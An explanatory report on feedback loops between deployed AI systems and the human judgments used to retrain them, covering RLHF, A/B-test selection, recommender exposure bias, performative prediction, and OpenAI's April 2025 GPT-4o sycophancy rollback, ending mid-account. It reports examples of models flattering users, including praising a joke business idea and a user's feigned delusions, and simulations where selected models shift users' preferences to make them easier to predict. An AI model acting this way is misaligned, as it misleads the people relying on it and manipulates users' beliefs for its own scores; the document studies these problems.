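# Feedback loops between deployed AI systems and the human judgments used to train them

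## How a model's answers return to it as training signal

A feedback loop in machine learning occurs when a system's outputs influence the data on which developers later train it. People who use a chat assistant rate its answers, accept or ignore its suggestions, and start or cancel subscriptions. The developer uses these reactions to train the next version and to decide which version to release. The assistant has already influenced these reactions by determining which answers people saw, and it may also have changed what they consider a good answer or put some of them off using it. Similar loops occur in video recommendation, coding tools, credit scoring and predictive policing.

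Feedback is any rating, choice or behaviour by a person that a developer takes as evidence of how good an output was. It becomes a training signal once the developer uses it to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. This loop can improve a model because users notice mistakes that its developer missed. It can also mislead the developer, because a rise in approval does not by itself show that the answers got better.

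### From an answer to a training example

Suppose a job applicant asks an assistant to assess her cover letter. The letter is three pages long and never mentions the job, but the assistant calls it excellent. She presses the thumbs-up button, sends the letter, and opens the assistant again the next day. The thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a judgment she gave on purpose. Her return is implicit feedback, a behaviour that the developer may read as a judgment. Implicit feedback comes from every user, including those who don't bother to rate answers, but it is much harder to interpret than explicit feedback, which has a fairly clear meaning. The applicant may have come back because she liked the answer, or because she had another letter to write.

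The simplest of the developer's several uses for this exchange is to collect answers that people approved of and train the model to imitate them in response to the same requests. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, cites a 2017 dialogue model trained on answers that people had labelled correct. It also cites a 2019 chit-chat system trained after deployment to imitate the human side of its conversations.

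The developer can instead ignore the rating and keep only the request, have the model write several new answers to it, and pay people to compare them. Or it can use the thumbs-up as one of many labels for a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score outputs. Each of these uses puts her conversation into training, but if the developer keeps only her request, her approval of the flattering answer has no effect.

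### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a way of training a model on such preferences. *Bridging the Gap* states the ideal as an optimisation problem. Let *h* be a function that takes a request *x* and the model's answer and returns a person's judgment as a number. The developer wants the weights θ that make the average judgment as high as possible over the requests that people send:

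$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[h(x, M_\theta(x))\right]$$

Having a person judge every answer the model writes during training would cost far too much, so the reward model scores the answers instead.

To build one, the developer has the model write two or more answers to the same request and asks a rater to pick the better. This is a preference comparison. According to the survey, rankings tend to be easier to collect than numerical scores, which vary a good deal from one rater to the next and may not separate answers of similar quality. The developer then fits the reward model to the comparisons, commonly with the Bradley–Terry formula, an old tool from the statistics of paired contests. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

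$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the raters split evenly, the difference is zero.

In the last stage, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the scores are reliable only for answers similar to those the raters saw. Researchers at OpenAI applied the method to summarization in 2019 and 2020 and to instruction following in 2022.

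The reward model extends each judgment to answers that no one has rated. If raters prefer answers that praise cover letters, the assistant may learn to praise business plans as well. The method also combines many people's judgments into one score. *Bridging the Gap* acknowledges that different people may give contradictory feedback on the same output and that a single function might not capture the disagreement. The score then depends on the mix of people who supplied the comparisons.

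### The training route and the selection route

The training route described so far uses feedback to change a model's weights. Developers also use feedback to decide which candidate model to release, keep or withdraw, which is the selection route. They usually do this with an A/B test, in which they give randomly chosen users different versions and compare their reactions.

Suppose a developer trains two candidate models on slightly different mixtures of data and gives each to 10,000 users. A month later, 7,000 people still use the first and 7,300 still use the second, so the developer releases the second. The developer chose the released weights based on retention, even though retention was never part of a loss function, the formula whose value training tries to reduce. Revenue can affect selection in the same way if the developer keeps the version that sells more subscriptions or puts its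 next budget into the product line that earns the most.

Selection shapes a model less precisely than training does. A choice between two candidates conveys at most one bit of information, while a reward model can learn from many thousands of comparisons, and selection has no effect unless the candidates differ in whatever makes people stay. However, the developer does not need to know what that is. If one candidate kept more users because it flattered them, a developer who chooses it for release also releases the flattery. The developer then draws its next training data from the released model's conversations, so selection also affects training.

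### What developers say they train on

AI developers now routinely train on conversations with consumer chatbots. In September 2026, Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as assistants whose developers train on consumer chats unless the user switches this off. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it improves ChatGPT by further training it on users' conversations, unless they opt out.

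Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the same arrangement as permission, saying in *Is my data used for model training?* that it uses chats and coding sessions if the user chooses to allow it. Engadget dates the change to August 2025, before which Anthropic did not train on consumer chats. Google's control for Gemini is a setting called Keep Activity, which is on by default. The social network X may pass public posts as well as conversations to xAI, the developer of Grok, and lists "accurate, relevant, and engaging responses" among its aims for training. Engadget reports that Meta gives users in the United States no way to opt out.

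Rating a model's answer can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If someone who has opted out rates an answer at OpenAI, the company may use the entire conversation for training. X applies the same rule and advises people who object not to submit feedback. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers, feedback sent with Keep Activity off includes the last 24 hours of the user's chats. Anthropic stores the whole conversation behind a rating for up to five years and may use it to study user behaviour and train models. It does not train on commercial customers' data by default, but it makes an exception for conversations they report through the thumbs buttons. Conversations from people who opted out can therefore still enter the training data, mostly when an answer pleased or annoyed them enough to rate it.

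These rules also determine whose feedback is used for training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in, so its user data presumably comes disproportionately from private use. Microsoft excludes from Copilot's training data anyone who has opted out or has not signed in, minors, people with organisational accounts, and users in six countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and South Korea. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that when a user opts out, their earlier data stays in models already trained.

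Microsoft goes furthest in training directly on market responses. It says it trains on people's interactions with advertisements, along with data from its search engine, news service and Copilot. In an earlier announcement, *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, it wrote that its models could learn from aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and could learn from advertising segments what is "most interesting and compelling to consumers". It did not explain how a click on an advertisement becomes a training example.

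Companies also pay people to judge responses. Google's reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether the responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists crowd workers among the company's data sources. Anthropic also uses a written set of principles, its "constitution", to guide judgments about outputs.

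The policies list which data the companies collect and what they allow themselves to do with it, often using the verb "may". They do not specify whether a given thumbs-up trains a reward model, supplies text for a model to imitate, or only sends a conversation to a reviewer. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) note in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* that providers disclose little about how they route feedback or build it into later updates.

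The selection route is even harder to see from outside. OpenAI tells business customers that any data they share will help it "measure model quality" and will inform both evaluation and training. Google generates metrics on how people use Gemini and keeps a record of how often each person uses it until that person deletes the account. OpenAI's report on an update it withdrew in April 2025 lists small A/B tests among the company's checks before a release. These documents show that the companies measure use. It is reasonable to infer from how they earn their money that retention or revenue tips the choice between two candidate models, but none of these policies sets out such a rule.

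### How a system distorts the feedback it receives

Exposure bias arises because people can judge only what the system shows them. If an assistant never gives a blunt assessment of a cover letter, applicants have no chance to rate one highly. Designers of recommender systems can partly correct for this by weighting each reaction according to how likely the item was to appear. Rater shift is a change in a person's standards or beliefs caused by the system's earlier outputs. After a year of polished, confident answers, a user may mark down a hesitant answer that she would once have found honest. Audience shift is a change in who gives feedback, as people join, leave or switch systems. When users who dislike flattery cancel their subscriptions, the remaining ratings come from people who mind it less.

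Researchers in algorithmic fairness had already sorted such loops by mechanism. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions about people, such as loans and college admissions, and distinguishes five loops by the part of the process that a decision feeds back into.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
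|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system next time | Non-native speakers give up a voice assistant that mishears them |
| Individual | The person's actual traits or opinions | A news recommender shifts its readers' political views |
| Feature | What the system records about the person | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from applicants it accepted |
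| Outcome | The result that the system tries to predict | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

Audience shift resembles the sampling loop, rater shift resembles the individual loop, and exposure bias resembles the ML model loop. The match is loose because a loan applicant is subject to the system's decision, whereas a rater judges the system.

Once non-native speakers stop using the voice assistant, it receives recordings only from native speakers. Its measured accuracy may well look fine, so the developer may overlook the problem, and the next model works even worse for non-native speakers.

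Pagan and colleagues also simulated a platform that recommends a single item to 1,000 users in two groups, one more interested in the item than the other. In the sampling version, users who did not get the recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to belong to whichever group was then larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there. In the feature version, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As new observations of users' clicks replaced the faulty ones, the error fell to about zero within 50,000 steps. The simulations are deliberately simple, and their rules largely determine their results, but they show that a loop can remove a bias as well as create one.

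### Correction and confound

A feedback loop corrects a model when the feedback changes because the outputs changed, and when the people giving it can tell better outputs from worse ones. For example, users might mark down answers with wrong dates, and the developer might train on those ratings. The loop has corrected the model if its new answers have fewer wrong dates and similar users approve of them more often. A confound is any other cause of a change in feedback that the developer mistakes for a change in quality. Audience shift, a change in who gives the feedback, is the easiest confound to illustrate with numbers.

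Suppose an assistant that habitually flatters has 1,000 users. The 400 who like flattery approve of 90% of its answers, and the 600 who want candour approve of 50%. If each user rates one answer, that gives 360 + 300 = 660 approvals, or 66%. If 300 of the users who want candour then leave, the remaining 700 give 360 + 150 = 510 approvals, or about 73%. Approval has risen by seven points although no answer has improved, and a developer who changed the model in the meantime may well credit that change for the rise.

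Here the developer would at least notice from the user count that 30% of the audience had left. But suppose 300 newcomers who like flattery replace them. The assistant again has 1,000 users, approval rises to 78%, and both figures look healthy. The developer could find the problem by computing approval separately for each group, which would still give 90% and 50%, but only if it knew the groups existed.

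An A/B test only partly protects against the bias caused by users leaving. It shows both versions to the same audience at the same time, so earlier departures affect both equally, but they can still change which version wins. For example, if 600 users prefer candid answers and 400 prefer flattering ones, candour wins by 600 votes to 400. If 300 of the users who prefer candour then leave, flattery wins by 400 to 300. In a reward model fitted to these votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering answer's advantage rises from ln(400/600), about −0.41, to ln(400/300), about +0.29. Training then encourages flattery instead of discouraging it, which gives the 300 remaining users who prefer candour another reason to leave.

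The makeup of an audience can shift real language models in this way, at least in the laboratory. Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on synthetic feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other from the reverse. Both copies had the same questions and candidate answers. On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, the copies chose different answers 12% of the time for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of that disagreement may be noise from the training process, since the study included no pair of copies trained on identical audiences. Noise is less likely to explain the direction of the disagreement, because in all five runs for each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average.

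In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with one run per condition, the researchers gradually replaced each copy's own audience with the general population, and disagreement fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. The 90/10 split was a stress test, and the researchers did not test any deployed assistant. A developer using this remedy would need feedback from people who do not use its product, including those who have left, and would have to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.

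## Recommender systems that learn from what they chose to show

Recommender systems are the oldest well-studied case of a model that learns from reactions to its own output. A video platform may hold many thousands of titles, while a subscriber's screen has room for a few dozen. The recommender estimates how likely she is to watch each title and fills the screen with the highest-scoring ones. The developer records what she plays and trains the next version on that record. Nearly all of this data is implicit feedback, meaning that her preferences are inferred from her behavior, and most of it is subject to exposure bias, because what she plays depends on what she was shown. If the first version never offers her a documentary, the second is unlikely to offer one either, because its training data will contain little evidence that she would watch it.

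### Algorithmic confounding

A subscriber plays a film partly because she likes it and partly because the platform showed it to her. A developer who treats every play as evidence of taste confuses the two causes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. No platform records what its users would have enjoyed most, so the three researchers simulated a platform whose users' preferences they knew.

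The platform had 100 users with fixed tastes, so an item's value to a given user never changed. Users could judge most of that value before choosing. Ten new items arrived each round, and each user picked one item from a list that mixed new arrivals with recommendations. An item in tenth place had about 16% of the weight in a user's choice that it would have had in first place.

The researchers compared four common ways to rank items: by overall popularity, by how well their attributes matched the user's tastes, by what the user's friends had chosen, and by matrix factorization, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from the record of who chose what. They also included two benchmarks, a random ranking and an ideal ranking based on each item's true value to the user.

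In one set of runs, the researchers trained each method once, after 50 rounds without recommendations, and followed the users for another 50 rounds. In the other, they began after ten rounds and retrained the method in each of the next 90 on all the users' choices so far. To measure conformity, they paired each user with the user the recommender scored as most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Like-minded people share some choices even with perfect recommendations, so the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under the ideal ranking.

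When the recommender was trained only once, the excess overlap was small and soon disappeared. With repeated training, every method except random ranking made users more alike than their tastes justified. The excess kept growing, with no matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who got the least value generally had the most excess overlap with their neighbours. Across the whole population, users became most alike under popularity ranking and least alike under attribute matching.

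The simulation shows that retraining can have this effect, but not how often it does on real platforms. The researchers kept users' tastes fixed, so the growing conformity came entirely from what users saw and in what order.

Confounding also biases tests of a new recommender on an old platform's records, in favour of methods that resemble the one the platform was using. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a research website that recommends films by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of similar people. Many researchers test their methods on its public ratings, and other collaborative filtering methods will probably do well in those tests.

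More recent simulations start from real purchase data and reach conflicting results about variety. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon data and found that the loop made each person's purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on a few popular items. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), individual variety fell over time with every recommender and dataset tested when the rate at which users adopted recommendations was held constant. The 2026 simulations separate the effect of using a recommender more heavily from the effect of letting the loop run longer. Some of the disagreement may come from mixing these two effects, since a recommender could broaden what people buy when they first adopt it and narrow it again as retraining continues.

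### Evidence from live platforms

Netflix has tested whether improvements to its recommender concentrate viewing on hits. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the original recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. The improvements raised total viewing and the share of it that came from recommendations. They also moved viewing away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, and had little effect on niche ones.

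The researchers attribute this to the amount of data available for each title. When a recommender has too little evidence about who would like a less popular title, it recommends a hit instead. A better algorithm can find the audience for a moderately popular title from the same evidence, but a niche title still has too few viewers for the improvement to matter much. On this account, better algorithms reduce exposure bias for moderately popular titles and leave most of it in place for niche ones.

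Both groups in the experiment used recommenders shaped by Netflix's earlier recommendations, so it measured the effect of better algorithms within the loop, not the effect of removing it. All the authors worked for Netflix during the project, and they measured success by viewing, which can rise even if subscribers are no happier with what they watch.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines retraining through a temporary campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022 to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. In the researchers' sample of 200,000 people, 18.5% of the treated group and 2.3% of the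 control group received one of the videos.

The campaign backfired. During its one week, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app in those hours than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks after the boost ended, night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It had shown these users little celebrity content, so they had few chances to reveal their interest until the reminder gave them one. Over the following eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in treated users' feeds was about 3.9% larger than in the control group's, and the share of anime was about 2.5% larger, while the shares of books and cars were smaller. Before the experiment, the categories that gained had tended to appear in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content.

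This explanation is an inference, because the platform randomised the boost and not the retraining. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only about 0.6% after the campaign, much less than gaming, which fits the explanation rather poorly. Treated users also became more likely to play videos from almost every category in their feeds. Either better matching or a change in the users could have caused this.

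If the researchers are right, the loop corrected the recommender's estimate of what people would watch but also defeated the campaign's purpose. The platform ranks videos by predicted actions such as viewing time, likes and shares, which don't show whether a viewer is glad to be awake at 3 a.m. or will regret it.

### Test versions that learn from each other

The feedback loop can also bias the A/B tests that platforms use to choose between recommenders. An A/B test assumes that what happens in one group does not affect the other, but two recommenders that train on the same records violate this assumption. Suppose 95% of users have the old recommender and 5% have a new one. Almost all the clicks in the shared records are then reactions to the old recommender's lists, so the new one learns mostly from choices it did not make. Bias from this kind of data sharing is known as symbiosis bias,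 the term used in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025).

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the bias as the effect measured in the test minus the effect of giving the new version to everyone, and argue that it usually favours the version already in use. A small trial may also understate the full effect for reasons besides the training data. For instance, an obscure game needs many players before it can catch on, and creators don't adapt their work to a ranking that few people see.

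The two researchers work at the gaming platform Roblox and give two examples from live experiments. A new thumbnail format made no significant difference in tests but was followed by a gain after launch. Changes to the ranking formula produced larger gains after launch than in tests. The researchers report no effect sizes. They suggest that creators had also updated their thumbnail images, so learning from better data may explain only part of the thumbnail gain.

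One remedy is to train each version only on its own group's clicks, but that requires separate training systems and leaves a small test group with little data. *BAFF* (2026) filters which records the two versions share in online advertising auctions, where only a winning bid produces a record to learn from. In a live bidding system, this compromise gave less biased comparisons than sharing all records or none. Without some correction, a developer may discard the better model even if no user has left and nobody's tastes have changed.

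### Inverse-propensity weighting

The standard correction for exposure bias divides each observation by its propensity, the probability that it would appear in the data, so that unlikely observations get more weight. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) adapted the technique from causal inference in *Recommendations as Treatments*, which compares recommending a film to choosing a drug for a patient. In both cases, researchers see the result only for people who received the treatment.

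Suppose 100 fans of a genre and 100 other people use a platform. A film would please 80% of the fans and 20% of the others, so its true approval rate is 50%. The recommender shows it to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others.

| | Fans | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| See the film | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| See it and like it | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Weight of each viewer | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 1/0.1 = 10 | |
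| Weighted likes | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raw approval rate is 74 out of 100, or 74%. With weighting, each fan who saw the film stands for slightly more than one fan, and each of the others stands for ten people. The estimate becomes 100 out of 200, which restores the true 50%. In general, if *N* people use the platform, *y* is 1 for a viewer who liked the film and 0 for one who didn't, and *p* is that viewer's probability of seeing it, the estimate is

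$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{viewers}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Schnabel and colleagues tested the technique on a partly synthetic set of film ratings that covered every user and every film. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, making some star ratings more likely to appear than others, as in real data. Then they compared two flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for some one-star ratings, and the other predicted five stars for the same number of four-star ratings.

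The predictor with the four-star mistakes was better, with a true average error of 0.026 stars against 0.102. But one-star ratings rarely appeared in the revealed data, so a plain average made the better predictor look far worse, at 0.173 against 0.011. Averaged over 50 samples, the weighted estimates matched both true values. Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting in their simulation with repeated training. In that preliminary test, weighting could raise the value users got from their choices while making those choices less alike.

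The method works only if every person has some chance of seeing the film. If the platform shows it only to fans, no weight can recover the others' opinion. The developer must also know the probabilities. A platform that randomises its recommendations can record these probabilities, but where users find films for themselves, the developer has to estimate how likely each was to watch. In the example, a developer who mistook the others' 10% chance of seeing the film for 20% would count each of their two likes as five and arrive at 45%. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes evaluating such probabilities for exposure bias as an open problem.

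Weighting also makes estimates noisier. Ten people represent all 100 non-fans, so if three of them had liked the film instead of two, the estimate would have been 55% rather than 50%. Platforms can get better evidence by showing people things the recommender would not have chosen. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix replaced randomly selected recommendations with titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, to measure how much a recommendation by itself affects what people watch.

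Weighting does not correct for rater shift, because it changes how much each opinion counts but not the opinion itself. Suppose that after a year of similar recommendations, 40 of the 100 non-fans would like the film instead of 20. The recommender still shows it to ten of them, and four approve. The weighted estimate is now 80 + 40 likes out of 200 people, or 60%. This correctly measures what users like today, but the developer cannot tell from it that the platform's own recommendations added ten percentage points. To find that out, the developer would need to compare these users with similar people who had not received those recommendations. Weighting also cannot account for people who have cancelled their subscriptions, since their chance of seeing the film is zero.

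### Performative prediction

When a prediction changes the outcome it is about, retraining on new outcomes is a pursuit of a moving target. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when the pursuit comes to an end. Let θ again be the model's weights, and let *D*(θ) be the distribution of data that results when the developer deploys that model. The loss ℓ measures the error on one data point *z*. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

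$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A performative optimum is a model with the lowest possible performative risk. A developer who simply retrains does something easier, which is to take the data produced by the current model and find the best fit to them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

If this step returns the model that the developer already has, the model is a stable point.

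Suppose a platform predicts that its users will watch an average of θ hours of crime drama each week. It recommends more crime drama when θ is higher, and users watch an average of 1 + 0.5θ hours. Each new model predicts the average from the previous round. If the first model predicts 0, users watch 1 hour. The next model predicts 1, and users watch 1.5 hours, then 1.75, then 1.875. The average approaches 2 hours, because a prediction of 2 leads to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 hours of viewing.

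At that point, the model's predictions match average viewing exactly. But users would have watched only one hour if the model had predicted zero, so the predictions cause half of their viewing. Stability means only that the model and the data agree, so it isn't evidence that the second hour was worth watching.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

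ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the data must move by less than the model does. In the crime drama example, if only the average moves, ε is 0.5, and the distance to the stable point halves with every retraining. If viewing were 1 + 1.5θ instead, the averages would be 1, 2.5 and 4.75 hours and would keep growing.

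*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a later survey, emphasises that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The theorem does not directly cover large neural networks, because their loss does not generally have the required shape. It also makes the strong assumption that a given model always produces the same data, however long people have been using it, whereas viewers' tastes may depend on years of earlier recommendations.

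In the crime drama example, the stable point is also the performative optimum if the spread of viewing stays constant. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and their example can be adapted to clicks. Suppose that half of a platform's users are fans, who would click on an item 70% of the time if predictions had no influence on them, and the rest would click 30% of the time. The model predicts a rate of 50% plus θ for fans and 50% minus θ for the others. Each percentage point of θ raises the fans' actual rate by 0.2 points and lowers the others' by the same amount.

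| Model | Predicted clicks, fans / others | Actual clicks, fans / others | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point (θ = 0.25) | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.188 |
| Performative optimum (θ ≈ 0.33) | 83% / 17% | 77% / 23% | 0.183 |

The performative optimum exaggerates the difference between the groups but still has the smaller error. This is because it drives the groups further apart, and people who almost always or almost never click are easier to predict than people who might do either. A low performative risk therefore does not prove that a recommender serves its users well.

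Under Perdomo and colleagues' conditions on the loss, the stable point and the optimum are close together when the model has little influence on the data. They can be far apart when its influence is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where retraining reliably converges to a single stable point with the highest performative risk of any model.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

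Ordinary retraining doesn't reward a model for making people predictable, because it takes the latest data as given, but choosing among several models can. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. In a news recommender, the change may be in who uses the service (audience shift) or in what a given user wants to read (rater shift). A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its readers, or by changing the readership until clicks are easier to predict.

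Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if changing the data would improve a model's performance but the training method does not lead the model to change it. Training on immediate error usually hides the incentive to change users, because the benefit comes only later. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of models from the best 20% and randomly varies the copies' training settings, such as how fast they learn.

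They tested this in two deliberately simple environments. In one, a model had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed all variation from the other in the next round, so a model could make a larger error in one round to get an easier task in the next.

The other environment was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a model played against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it reduced the next round's reward by a full point. Since the researchers had set the model to maximise only its current reward, it should have learned to defect.

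Models trained without selection among competitors almost always behaved as intended. With population-based training and a large population, they often sacrificed current performance for future gains. Larger populations and more frequent selection both made this more common. Some models happened to make their own later rounds easier, scored well at selection, and were copied into the next generation, so no individual model had to plan ahead.

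This result also appeared without competition between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers tried Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward for each action. Although they ran it without selection and set it to ignore future rewards, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. When a model usually repeats its last move, cooperation mostly follows cooperation and defection mostly follows defection, so its estimates credit cooperation with a reward that the previous move earned.

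Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news service. When an article appeared at the top of a reader's page, readers of that type became more interested in its topic. They also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them. The researchers compared a recommender trained in the ordinary way with a population of 20 recommenders, selecting among the 20 every ten steps.

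Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the readership and its interests faster, and changed interests more overall. In typical runs, one type of reader made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection led to larger shifts only above 60% accuracy, and to smaller ones at low accuracy. The researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the results do not measure how strongly real news feeds change people. They do show that the method of choosing among models can amplify whatever influence exists.

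As a remedy, the researchers proposed context swapping, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment during training. If a model makes its environment easier, the next model placed there benefits instead, so the first gains no advantage in selection. In the two simple environments, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection, although models still cooperated up to 20% of the time in small populations with very frequent selection. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

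Selection in commercial development works in a similar way. In a typical A/B test, each candidate keeps the same users for the whole trial, so a version that makes its users more loyal or more predictable scores better at the end. A good result with users can have an unwelcome cause, as when the test before OpenAI's April 2025 update favoured a flattering model. Developers compare far fewer candidates than population-based training does, and less often, so the selection pressure towards influencing users is presumably weaker. Developers could move users between versions during a trial, as context swapping does, but they would then have trouble detecting real long-term benefits.

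*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes to predict, before release, how a recommender would change its users' preferences. Training then penalises departures from what the paper calls safe shifts. The reference points for these shifts include users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

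In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed much closer to the safe shifts than those trained without it. Ranking the recommenders by their predicted effects also gave the same order as ranking them by the simulation's true preferences. On a real platform, nobody can observe preferences directly, so developers could check the predictions only against behaviour. They would also need to model how people choose and decide which changes count as safe, which researchers disagree about.

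## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Users' approval had been used both as training data for the update and as a reason to release it.

OpenAI explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the more technical *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. In November, The New York Times published Hill and Valentino-DeVries's (2025) investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. The sources largely agree on the order of events but differ on what OpenAI's testers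 noticed and how certain the cause is.

### From many candidates to one release

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small changes to training, which engineers had often tested separately. For the April update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions with slightly different recipes, hoping to improve the model's science, coding and less measurable qualities such as intuition. They kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety.

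OpenAI ran these tests offline, on fixed sets of requests rather than live conversations. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts) were used mainly to track progress. Yet, as Fortune pointed out, OpenAI had already stated in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that the assistant was there to help users, not flatter them.

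OpenAI then A/B tested the remaining candidates on some of its users. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH did less well in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway and later said it had done so because of the positive signals from test users.

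The two accounts conflict on whether the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. If the employees are right, OpenAI had more evidence than a vague feeling, and a better test might have changed the decision only by measuring a problem it already knew about.

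### Release and rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He also conceded that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 26 April.

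Users soon posted examples of sycophantic replies. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

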